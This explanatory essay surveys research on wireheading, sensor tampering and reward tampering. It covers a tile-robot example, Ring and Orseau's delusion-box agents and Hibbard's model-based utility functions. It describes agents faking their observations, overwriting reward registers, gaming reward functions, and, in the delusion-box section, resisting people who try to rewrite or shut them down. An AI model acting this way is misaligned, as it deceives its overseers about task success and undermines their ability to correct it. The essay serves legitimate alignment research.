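# Wireheading and sensor tampering: does the agent's goal refer to the wrong thing?

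## What wireheading and sensor tampering are, and two explanations of them

Wireheading and sensor tampering are two ways an artificial agent can earn a high score without doing the task its designers intended. An agent wireheads when it raises its reward by acting on the mechanism that produces the reward, for example by writing a large number into the memory register that holds it. An agent tampers with a sensor when it changes what the scoring mechanism can observe, so that a bad situation registers as a good one. AI safety researchers study both because much of machine learning relies on scores, and an agent skilled enough to act on the world may also be able to manipulate its score.

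The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described a rat that pressed its pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and began again. The name "wirehead" for a human addict of this kind comes from Larry Niven's science fiction. The usual date for it, 1969, may be wrong, because a reader in the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* did not find the word in Niven's story from that year but did find it in one from 1973.

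The behaviour has two competing explanations. On the reference account, the agent's goal is about the signal when it should be about the outcome the signal indicates. On the exploitation account, the designers specified the objective correctly and the agent pursued it rationally, by the most rewarding route available.

### From a battery reading to a reward

The problem usually comes up in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. The *agent* is the system that acts, and its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and a good policy yields a large total. The *reward function* is the rule, usually a computer program, that calculates this number from information about the world.

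Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this arrangement splits the work of getting a task done in two. Engineers build an agent that is good at collecting reward, and they build a reward process, which includes sensors, a reward function and sometimes a way for a user to correct that function. They hope that collecting reward and doing the task will coincide. Everitt and colleagues drop the standard theory's assumption that they do, and distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if reward tracked the task as the designers meant it to.

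A laptop's battery display shows how two such numbers can differ. Suppose the corner of the screen reads "84%". That reading is evidence that certain pixels are lit, that a display program has received the number 84, that a circuit in the battery has calculated 84 from its stored measurements of current, and that the battery holds about 84 per cent of its full charge. The user cares about the charge, because it determines when the laptop will switch off. But the charge is also the furthest of these from the screen, and the reading can stop matching it at any step in between. The current sensor may drift, the calculation may ignore the wear on an old cell, the display program may have a bug, or someone may paste a sticker over the corner of the screen. It is much harder to make the reading wrong about the pixels than about the charge.

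The charge is the *distal outcome*, or referent, which is the state of the world that the designers meant the signal to report. The digits on the screen are the *proximal signal*, which reaches the user directly. Someone who wants the screen to read "100%" can plug in the charger, feed a false number to the display program, or repaint the pixels, but only the first charges the battery.

### Where the chain can break

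A similar chain produces a reward. The state of the world affects a sensor, the sensor passes data to the reward function, and the reward function computes a number and stores it in a register, where the agent's learning or planning system reads it. An agent that can act on the world may be able to act on any of these links.

Sensor tampering happens at the top of the chain. The agent changes what the reward function receives about the world but leaves the function itself alone, so Everitt and colleagues call it reward-function input tampering. In *reward-function tampering*, one link further down, the agent changes the program, its parameters, or the human feedback that trains it. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum. At the bottom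 of the chain, the agent can overwrite the register, so its reward no longer depends on the sensor or the program.

In *specification gaming*, the reward function receives accurate information and works exactly as written, but the agent scores well by doing something the function's designers did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and therefore makes new ones.

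The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* classifies these behaviours by the conditions they require. Gaming can occur in any setting, even when the agent is outside its environment, as a chess program is outside the board. Sensor tampering requires a reward function that depends on partial observations of the world, so that two different states can produce the same observation. Tampering with the function or the register requires the agent to be part of the world it acts on and able to reach its own reward machinery. According to the post, a gaming agent cares about the real world in the wrong way, while an agent that engages in any of the kinds of tampering doesn't care about the real world.

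Writers define "wireheading" differently. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for direct control of the reward signal. Everitt and colleagues note that other writers apply it to reward-function tampering. They prefer "reward tampering" as the general term and exclude gaming from it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats gaming and tampering as two branches of "reward hacking". In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), wireheading covers any interference with how rewards are computed or observed, so it includes tampering with the sensor as well as the register. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, would extend the term to agents that have no reward signal, if they choose to enter a "delusion box" that rewrites their observations.

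Distinguishing these behaviours is useful, whatever they are called, because they need different remedies. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* says that gaming calls for a better reward function, while wireheading calls for an architecture in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. A better reward function is not enough to prevent wireheading because an agent may be able to replace the program that computes its reward.

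The boundary between tampering and gaming is not sharp, however. *Defining AI wireheading* describes a weather-controlling AI tasked with raising air pressure. If the AI seizes the world's barometers and sets them high, or builds a small dome around each one and pumps in air, it is wireheading. If it floods the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it is not wireheading, because the pressure really has risen, though the result may be catastrophic. The post's criterion for wireheading is that the agent manipulates a *narrow* measurement channel, one much smaller than the thing it measures, so that the channel no longer measures that thing. If the domes grew until they merged into one around the planet, the case would gradually change from clear wireheading to something that clearly isn't.

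### A robot with ten dirty tiles

A floor has ten dirty tiles. A robot can clean one tile per step and has 20 steps. At each step, its reward is the fraction of tiles that look clean to its camera. If it cleans, its reward rises by 0.1 per step, from 0.1 at the first step to 1.0 at the tenth, which adds up to 5.5. It then gets 1.0 at each of the ten remaining steps, for a total of 15.5.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot that shuts its eyes so that it sees no mess. Now suppose our robot can do something more elaborate and cover its lens, in a single step, with a picture of a clean floor. Every tile then looks clean from the first step to the last, and the total reward is 20. If the reward depended on the tiles themselves, a robot that covered its lens and did nothing else would earn 0.

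| What the robot does | Link it changes | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans all ten tiles | None | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Covers the lens at step 1, then idles | What the camera sees | 20 | 0 |
| Makes the scoring program return 1.0 for any picture, then idles | The reward function | 20 | 0 |
| Writes the largest possible number into the register, then idles | The reward signal | As much as the register can hold | 0 |

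The last two rows assume that these changes also take one step. Gaming needs a different reward function. Suppose the robot earned one point for each tile that went from dirty to clean. Cleaning the tiles without adding dirt would earn it 10 points. If it then used its ten spare steps to repeatedly tip dirt back onto a tile and clean it up, it would earn 15, without covering the lens or changing the program.

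A robot can cover its lens without being mistaken about anything. It may accurately predict that the tiles will stay dirty and that the camera will show them as clean. Its reward depends on what the camera shows, so the dirt doesn't affect its choice, and neither would better eyesight or a better understanding of floors.

### The two accounts

That last point is the core of the reference account. Suppose two robots have the same body, camera, skill and accurate predictions. The first rates each plan by the picture it expects from the camera, and the second by the state in which it expects to leave the floor. The first covers its lens, a plan it rates at 20. The second rates covering the lens and idling at 0, covering it and then cleaning blind at 14.5, and simply cleaning at 15.5, so it cleans. The robots differ only in what their goals are about, so a defender of the reference account concludes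 that the goal's referent explains the tampering.

The account also explains why fixing one trick at a time does not work well. A designer can punish the first robot for covering its lens, but it may then use a mirror or tamper with the scoring program. *Stable Pointers to Value II* argues that designers cannot list in advance everything they would need to punish, especially when the agent keeps getting smarter and the punishing mechanism stays the same. Changing how the agent evaluates its plans removes the motive for all of these tricks. Hibbard describes his own choices in a similar way. He writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he judges that future by his current motives, which concern his health and the people close to him. The contentment he would feel as an addict does not affect his decision.

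Defenders of the exploitation account start by pointing out that nothing malfunctioned. The robot had an objective, considered the available plans and chose the best one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says that, from the agent's point of view, such a strategy is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works". The designers' wish for a clean floor was never in the machine, so on this view it is odd to say the machine misunderstood it. *Defining AI wireheading* treats wireheading as a failure of alignment, but it also gives the example that the opposing account has the most trouble explaining. If the owners of an AI want a high score in some contest and do not mind how the AI gets it, then an AI that seizes the scoring system is following a correct objective. The same machine doing the same thing would count as wireheading if its owners wanted something else, which suggests that what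 "the goal should have been about" is a fact about the owners.

A defender of this account therefore explains tampering by the agent's opportunity to do it. Everitt and colleagues give a test that needs no theory of reference. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can bring the event about and the event raises its observed reward. Covering the lens meets both conditions. They add that an agent may not need advanced causal reasoning to find a way to tamper, since agents are often competent at a task before they understand it.

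Both explanations have a weakness. Defenders of the reference account have to explain what makes a goal be about the tiles themselves, which is much harder than drawing the distinction. A robot can use the tiles in its calculations only by representing them, and that representation can be wrong. One commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* claimed that an agent that judges its plans with a model of the world would reject every form of tampering. Another replied that this depends on what the agent's value function contains, since it could rate tampered futures highly. The weakness of the exploitation account is the word "correctly". Its defenders have to explain in what unusual sense an objective is correct if it ranks a taped-over lens above a clean floor.

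### Three senses of "correctly specified"

In the weakest sense, an objective is correctly specified when the agent maximises exactly the reward function its designers wrote. The lens-covering robot meets this definition, as does every agent that games its reward function, however poor that function is. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish good objectives from bad ones.

On a more demanding reading, the reward function must be right whenever its code and inputs are intact. The robot's objective meets this standard, because with a clear lens and an unaltered program, the fraction of tiles that look clean equals the fraction that are clean. The rule that gives a point per tile cleaned fails it, because that rule rewards tipping out dirt even when everything works. Everitt and colleagues make this reading precise for reward-function tampering. In their account, the user assumes certain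 conditions, typically that the agent leaves the program and the feedback alone, and hopes that the implemented reward function will then match the intended one, at least eventually. The agent tampers when its influence on the function makes one of these conditions fail.

On the strictest reading, the objective must match what the designers want in *every state that the agent can reach*. The robot's objective fails this requirement because the robot can reach a state where the tiles are dirty and the lens is covered, and in that state the observed reward is 1.0 per step while the intended reward is 0.

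Tampering is compatible with an objective that the agent optimises faithfully, and with one that is right under intact conditions. It is not compatible with an objective that is right everywhere, because the observed reward could not then rise while the intended reward fell. The exploitation account is therefore true of the robot if "correctly" has either of the first two meanings, and false if it means right everywhere. Some of the disagreement is only about what "correctly" means, and it ends once each side states its meaning.

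On the strict reading, whether a reward function is correct also depends on the agent's body and skill, because these determine which states it can reach. This helps the exploitation account. If the robot is bolted to a rail from which it cannot touch its lens, its program or its register, its reward function is correct in every state it can reach. Adding an arm that can touch them would make the same reward function incorrect, even with its code unchanged.

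### What each account predicts

If the reference account is right, changing what the goal is about should stop the tampering without reducing the agent's access or skill. The tampering should also not return as the agent becomes more capable, because a better planner with a goal about tiles is only better at getting tiles clean. Everitt and colleagues claim that, under stated assumptions, the designs they analyse remove the instrumental goal to tamper, however capable the agent is. An agent that still covered its lens to score well, even though its goal was demonstrably about the tiles, would be strong evidence against the account.

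If the exploitation account is right, tampering should increase with access and capability. With the same reward function, whether the robot tampers can depend on how long it needs to cover the lens, assuming it cleans no tiles in the meantime. A robot that gets the picture in place at the fifth step collects 16, more than the 15.5 it can earn by cleaning, so it should tamper. A robot that needs until the sixth step collects only 15, so it should clean. An observer who saw only the slower robot would have no warning that a robot one step faster would tamper instead of cleaning. Everitt and colleagues judged that the agents of their day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, and expected the problem to become more common as capability grew.

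*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) shows how strongly access to tampering can affect agents. It compared training runs of the same agents with and without an action that let them tamper with their reward. The reward was bounded and homeostatic, meaning roughly that it tops out once some quantity reaches its target level. On a task called DoorKey, agents with the tamper action solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. When each use of the action carried a small penalty of 0.01, they still solved it in only 3 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without the action. On another task, KeyCorridor, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. The experimenters had expected 6 of 20 with the action.

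These results fit the exploitation account well, but they do not count against the reference account, which also predicts that an agent without a tamper action won't tamper. To distinguish the two accounts, an experimenter has to keep the tamper action available and change only what the goal refers to.

That is easy with the tile robot, because the designer can write down either goal. It is not easy with a trained system. Training adjusts a policy based on reward, but *Clarifying wireheading terminology* warns that the resulting policy's goal need not be the reward function. A trained agent may aim at its reward, at the outcome, or at something else that correlated with both during training. An experimenter who wants to change what the agent's goal refers to must first find out what it currently refers to.

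## The delusion box: an agent that can rewrite its own observations

In a mathematical model, we know what an agent's goal refers to because the model's builder writes it down. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) compared four ideal agents with different goals. Each agent has access to a "delusion box", which sits between it and the world and can replace its observations with any the agent chooses. They argue that the agents that seek reward, a goal or correct predictions will all use the box constantly, but the agent that seeks knowledge will not.

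They present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also cautions that the arguments, though written in formal notation, are not complete proofs.

### The agent and the box

All four agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight at the start, updates those weights as it observes the world, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

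In the framework of Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, each input to the agent consists of an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards. Ring and Orseau replace that sum with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to any *history*, the full record of the agent's actions and observations so far. A horizon function sets how much utility counts at each future step. The agent works out what it might observe after each action, what it would do next in each case, and so on, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) later rigorously developed the mathematics of such utility functions, which they say Orseau's framework had only hinted at.

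Ring and Orseau then split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box. Observations from the inner environment pass through the box before reaching the agent. Each of the agent's actions consists of a move in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to show the same picture forever, or to change one number and leave everything else alone.

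The tile robot's picture of a clean floor works like a delusion box that can show only one thing. A full delusion box can also overwrite the reward, so it covers both sensor tampering and direct control of the reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later used a narrower version, a function that turns the reward the world supplies into the reward the agent observes.

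At the start, the agent does not know that the box exists or that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to be sufficiently confident of the box's existence for their arguments to hold. This is a substantial assumption, because AIXI does not always explore. *AIXIjs* (2017), a browser demonstration of AIXI and related agents, includes an agent that starts almost certain that the squares around it are traps. It stays in its corner for the whole run and never finds out that there are no traps.

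### Four utility functions

The agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy its goal, which count for more the sooner they arrive | Shows itself those observations |
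| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | A history to which it initially gave a low probability, judged a fixed number of steps ahead | Does not use it consistently |

Ring and Orseau calculate how confident the reinforcement-learning agent must be that the box exists before it is certain to use the box. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone.

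If the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1, it expects at least *P* per step. It gets 1 if the box exists, and at worst 0 if it doesn't. If the agent leaves the box alone, it expects at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × 1. It gets *r* if the box exists, and at best a perfect reward of 1 if it doesn't. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

*P* > *P* × *r* + 1 − *P*, which rearranges to *P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

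An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it by the time *P* exceeds 1/1.5, or about 0.67. At an average of 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The tile robot earned 15.5 over 20 steps by cleaning, an average of 0.775, so its threshold is about 0.82. The better an agent does without the box, the more confident it has to be before this argument applies.

The agent may use the box sooner than this, because the calculation makes the worst possible assumptions about using it. Suppose the agent expects the same average *r* from honest work whether or not the box exists, and still expects nothing from a failed attempt to use the box. It will then use the box once *P* exceeds *r*, which is 0.5 in the first example and 0.9 in the second. If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, any probability above zero is enough, as long as *r* is below 1.

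*AIXIjs* includes an example of this behaviour. An approximation of AIXI moves around a grid looking for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest number the software can safely handle, about 10<sup>16</sup>. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser as intended until the sensor-modifying tile is within six steps, then heads straight for it. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action brings the maximum reward. Its goal never changed and, as with the slower tile robot, nothing in its earlier behaviour showed that it would do this.

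The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal. Its utility is 1 when its observations satisfy a goal, which can happen only once, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose three observations in a row would satisfy the goal, but producing them without the box takes ten steps. The agent then expects at least *P* × 2<sup>−3</sup> with the box and at most 2<sup>−10</sup> without it. Its threshold for using the box is therefore at most *P* = 2<sup>−7</sup>, or about 0.008, which is far below the reinforcement-learning agent's threshold because the box saves so much time.

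For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau rely on an earlier result about ideal predictors. A predictor that initially gives the true environment probability *p* makes about −log *p* errors, which is about ten errors if *p* is 1/1024 and the logarithm is base 2. The environments that contain a box have a higher combined initial probability than any one of them alone. If their combined probability is 1/8, the agent makes only about three errors before concluding that there is a box. It can then program the box to output a predictable sequence, and it never has to learn how the rest of the world works.

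### Why the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Its utility is the negative of the total prior probability of the environments consistent with its history.

Suppose the agent has narrowed the world down to eight equally likely candidates, all of which contain a delusion box. It looks at an object that would be black in four of them and white in the other four. Whichever color it sees, it eliminates four candidates, and two more such observations can identify the world. If the agent had programmed the box to show white, it would have seen white in all eight candidates and eliminated none.

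In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau gives the intuition that an agent can easily fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own observations.

Ring and Orseau's formal claim covers only the optimal knowledge-seeking agent, which already knows how its environment will respond. They argue that this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The agent can still use the box to rule out environments that have no box, but not to learn which of the remaining environments it is in.

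The argument also depends on what the box can produce. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), it works if the box's programs cannot generate random observations. Random observations are a problem because they are improbable without being informative. In the example with eight candidates, suppose every candidate also contains a fair coin. Ten flips divide the probability of the agent's history by 1,024 but do not help it identify the world. Useful observations can divide that probability by at most eight, at which point the agent has identified the world, but more coin flips can keep lowering it indefinitely.

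Orseau himself raised the problem of noise in the 2013 interview. He said that the 2011 agent worked only in deterministic environments, that it might stare at a detuned television forever, and that "one could well consider this as 'self-delusion'". *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore proposed a different agent, which does not treat noise as information. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls the older kind "entropy-seeking" and the newer kind "information-seeking". The information-seeking agent values an observation by how much it changes the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in, so it places no value on a coin flip, which leaves those beliefs unchanged.

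*AIXIjs* tested entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents on a grid with a source of random noise next to the starting square. The two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. On a grid where the only noise came from the reward dispenser, the information-seeking agent explored an average of 98.8 per cent of the grid in 200 steps, compared with 86.9 and 72.7 per cent for the entropy-seeking agents. The gap was narrower when the agents used a simpler model of the grid, with averages of about 77 and 66 per cent.

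With the simpler model, the entropy-seeking agents also collected more reward than the AIXI approximation, even though they were not trying to collect any. They stayed on the dispenser because it was noisy. *AIXIjs* offers no confident explanation for why the AIXI approximation did so much worse. Still, the entropy-seeking agents' success shows that an agent's score can be misleading evidence of its goal.

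### "Just doing its job"

Ring and Orseau write that an agent that takes such a shortcut is, from its own perspective, "just doing its job", although it probably fails to do what its designers wanted. This is close to the exploitation account, because the reinforcement-learning agent's utility is the reward in its observation, and the box maximises that reward. *AIXIjs* goes further and calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent that wants to maximise reward. The threshold also fits this account, since it depends only on how likely the agent thinks the opportunity is and how much reward it could get otherwise.

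The goal-seeking agent is better evidence for the reference account. It has no reward signal to seize, and its designers may have written a sensible goal. Suppose they want a cup of tea on a table and define success as seeing one. The agent can meet that definition by having the box show it a cup of tea. Removing the reward signal does not prevent tampering if the goal that replaces it is also about observations. This matters for Dewey's observation-utility agents, which judge histories by a utility function rather than by the rewards they contain.

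The goal-seeking agent also maximised the function it was given, as a defender of the exploitation account can point out, but this makes the function "correctly specified" only in the weakest sense. Its definition of success is right only until the agent reprograms the box to alter its observations. The exploitation account explains why the agent does this. To explain why doing it counts as success, the defender has to mention that the goal concerns the sight of the tea and not the tea itself.

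The designers could try to repair the goal while still defining it over the agent's history. A history contains the agent's actions as well as its observations, so a utility function could ignore any cup of tea that appears while the box is running an altered program. But the designers would need to know which part of an action programs the box, and to anticipate every other device that could alter the agent's observations. Hibbard's model-based utility functions instead define the goal over the agent's model of the world.

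### Is the knowledge-seeking agent a counterexample?

The knowledge-seeking agent seems to be a problem for the reference account. Its utility function contains nothing about tiles, tea or any other distal outcome. It computes utility from its history, as the other three agents do, yet it has little reason to use the box. So a utility function that takes only signals as input does not always lead to tampering.

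A defender of the reference account can answer that a goal can be computed from signals without being about them. The goal-seeking agent gives an observation the same value wherever it comes from, whereas for the knowledge-seeking agent the value depends on the source. A white object produced by the inner environment may eliminate half of the candidate worlds, but it eliminates none if the agent ordered the box to display it. Ring and Orseau describe the other agents as interested only in "some inner value", and the knowledge-seeking agent as interested in every part of its environment.

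This answer is persuasive for deterministic worlds but less so for noisy ones. The 2011 agent's utility measures how improbable its history is. In a deterministic world, an improbable history is also informative, so the agent appears to seek knowledge. When the agent can watch coin flips, its history can become more improbable without becoming more informative, and the agent pursues improbability. The 2013 agent's utility measures information directly, so it ignores the coin. The noise test in *AIXIjs* is therefore close to the experiment that the reference account calls for, because the tempting option stayed available and the agents' behaviour changed with their utility functions. But watching noise is not tampering, so the test supports the account only by analogy.

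The knowledge-seeking agent is easier for the exploitation account to explain. It meets only one condition of Everitt and colleagues' test for an instrumental goal to tamper. It can reprogram the box, but a predictable output won't raise its score. Its behaviour does rule out a cruder version of the account, in which access and skill alone determine whether an agent tampers. All four agents have the same box and the same ideal planning ability, so only their utility functions can explain why one behaves differently.

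Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This seems too hopeful as a remedy for tampering. *Model-based Utility Functions* objects that the agent's utility function is very specialised, whereas designers need to prevent self-delusion in agents built for many purposes. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau counts it as an advantage that the agent needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world. This is a drawback for someone who wants a clean floor, because the agent's utility function doesn't rank a clean floor above a dirty one.

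### An agent with something to lose

In the model so far, nothing can harm an agent that uses the box. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's own code inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite that code. They also introduce a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 while its code matches the original and 0 otherwise.

Ring and Orseau argue that a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can come to behave exactly like the survival agent. In the case they analyse, the agent's code either stays intact or turns into a "simpleton" that always makes the same move and sets the box to output a reward of 0. The intact agent keeps the box at 1, so its reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact. This makes its utility function the same as the survival agent's. The argument covers only this kind of damage and an agent that already knows its environment, though they think the result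 applies more widely.

The agent in *AIXIjs* did nothing useful after it modified its sensors, but nothing in its grid threatened it. If people could switch the box off or rewrite the agent's code, the same kind of agent would have a reason to stop them. It could also detect their attempts, because it needs to overwrite only the reward and can leave its other observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau contrast the agent with a human drug user because the agent keeps its ability to reason and receive information.

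The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice because they must replace the observations themselves, which blinds them to danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, whether by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

The drive to survive also depends on the scale of the rewards. In Ring and Orseau's example, an intact agent gets 1 and a simpleton gets 0, so destruction is always a loss. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work that treats death as a permanent reward of 0 and finds that agents whose rewards are all negative behave suicidally.

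The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, since it can't learn much as a simpleton. But Ring and Orseau argue that it does not become a survival agent, because it must also keep discovering new things for its utility to rise.

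## A bridge-building agent whose goal is defined over a model of the world

An agent whose goal is to see a cup of tea can satisfy it with a delusion box. Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent instead rate its plans by what it believes about the cup itself. It would still learn about the cup through its camera, but a picture it had taped over the lens would give it no information about the cup, so it would gain nothing from the picture.

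*Model-based Utility Functions* splits the calculation of utility into two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes utility from the states of that model. Designers already did this for agents with preprogrammed models. Hibbard's agent has to learn its model, so when the designers write its goal, the agent does not yet represent the things the goal is about.

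### Learning a model and finding the goal in it

In this framework, a model is a program that takes in the agent's actions and produces observations, possibly with some randomness. Many programs could have produced the same history. The agent gives each program a prior probability, which halves with every extra bit of program length, and multiplies it by the probability that the program would produce the observations so far. It then adopts the program with the highest score.

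Suppose an agent has made five observations, four 1s and a 0. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 would produce that sequence with probability 0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.2, or about 0.082. A program that tosses a fair coin would produce it with probability 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.031. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its prior is twice as large and its relative score is 0.062, so the agent adopts the longer program. If it is two bits shorter, its score is 0.125, and the agent adopts it, at least until more data come in.

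While learning, the agent follows a separate utility function that makes it explore. It switches to its real goal at a set time, or once its predictions are accurate enough. Hibbard recommends that an agent in a complex environment keep learning after the switch, for example by alternating between the two functions.

The designers cannot name a variable in a program that does not exist yet, so they write a *specification*, a description that the agent later tries to match to some structure in its model. They might specify a person by name, address, physical description and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The method therefore depends on what the designers know about the environment in advance. They know everything about the environment in chess, so they can program the model directly, but they could not write a specification for an environment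 they knew nothing about. Hibbard places the physical world between these cases and expects the method to work there.

### Why the box stops paying

The agent's history rarely settles exactly what is going on in the world. The model usually allows several sequences of hidden states that fit what the agent has done and seen. The agent computes the utility of each sequence, weights it by its probability, and adds up the results:

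*u*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*<sub>*q*</sub>(*h*, *z*)

Here *h* is the history, *q* is the learned model, and *z* is one possible sequence of hidden states.

Suppose the tile robot thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a certain tile is clean, and its camera shows the tile's true state 95 per cent of the time. If it looks and sees a clean tile, the probability that the tile is clean rises to 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or about 0.83. If the robot had first covered its lens with the picture of a clean floor, it would have seen a clean tile in either case, so the probability would have stayed at 0.2. The same image leads to different utilities depending on what the robot did beforehand, which is why Hibbard's utility functions must depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

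With the model-based agent, designers also don't need to know in advance which actions would program the delusion box, as they did with the repaired goal-seeking agent. The model-based agent learns what its actions do to its observations as part of learning its model.

Covering the lens gains the robot nothing. Looking helps only when the robot can use what it sees to choose a better action, such as going to the tiles that are still dirty. Looking alone doesn't help because the robot gives the tile a 0.2 probability of being clean before it looks, and the probabilities it might hold afterward average out to the same 0.2.

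One of Hibbard's examples quantifies this benefit. A hidden variable is true or false, and its value is redrawn at random every four steps. The agent earns 1 each time it correctly guesses the variable's next value. It can watch the variable or replace what it sees with a value it chooses. If it watches, it guesses correctly on three of every four steps and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps replacing what it sees, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5. It therefore watches, whereas the prediction-seeking agent would keep replacing what it sees.

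One goal is about the observation and the other is about the variable behind it, which is the comparison the reference account calls for. However, *Model-based Utility Functions* acknowledges that it argues from two examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. The agent's reason to keep watching also depends on the variable changing randomly. If the variable followed a fixed pattern, an agent that had learned the pattern would neither gain nor lose anything by blinding itself.

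Hibbard arrived at the idea by examining his own motives. He writes that his dogs are out of sight, that he believes they are resting in the kitchen because he can't hear them, and that he judges them to be reasonably happy. He is evaluating the dogs as he represents them in his mental model. When he watches a film, he knows it is fiction, so what he sees changes his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one.

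In a 2013 note, Hibbard concedes that the method requires an accurate model of the environment, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways before it wireheads. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

This reply works well when the error affects everyday behaviour, but less well when the error shows up only in unusual situations. Suppose the tile robot understands floors but takes mirrors for windows. It may clean well for years. If it then compares thousands of plans, one that involves propping a mirror in front of a dirty corner may score highest because of the error in its model. The robot that covers its lens knows that the floor is dirty, whereas this robot has a goal about the right thing and a false belief about the world. Someone could stop it by correcting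 its belief about mirrors.

### Reward from beliefs

Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard showed only for specific cases how his utility functions avoid the delusion box. They set out general conditions under which an agent of this kind has no reason to tamper with the input to its reward function.

They define input tampering as changing the relationship between what the reward function observes and the features of the world that matter for the task, so that it falls outside the range the agent's designers intended. When a robot turns its head, its camera shows something different, but the relationship stays within the intended range. The definition has to mention features that matter for the task because a camera with a picture taped over it still shows what is in front of it, which is now the picture.

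In the example, an agent on a small grid earns reward for pushing diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. If the agent steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears on one square of its view and stays there as the agent moves. The agent can earn the most reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

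One remedy is to give the reward function the agent's whole history. The function could then give reward only for one exact series of moves that gets a real diamond to the goal. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. They call this remedy impractical because designers who knew the right moves could usually program them directly.

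Their other remedy, which follows Hibbard, gives the reward function the agent's *belief state*, a summary of what the agent has learned that it uses to predict what it will see next. In the grid, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it later, because a fifth fake diamond removes all the fakes. To predict what it will see then, the agent has to keep track of the real diamonds. It can therefore represent the goal location as empty while it sees four diamonds there.

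Defining the goal over the agent's belief state creates a new difficulty, because a belief state is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that produced it. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the world is in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old order would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes this into account may have a reason to prevent updates to its model, so that its later actions still serve its present objective. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe an agent that plans as if its current model will choose all its future actions. They show that this agent has no instrumental goal to influence later versions of the model.

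The result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the agent's predictive model is *private*, meaning the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. It also assumes distinct time steps and well-defined channels for actions and observations. Even then, the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has completed the task, because a belief state cannot contain information the agent never received.

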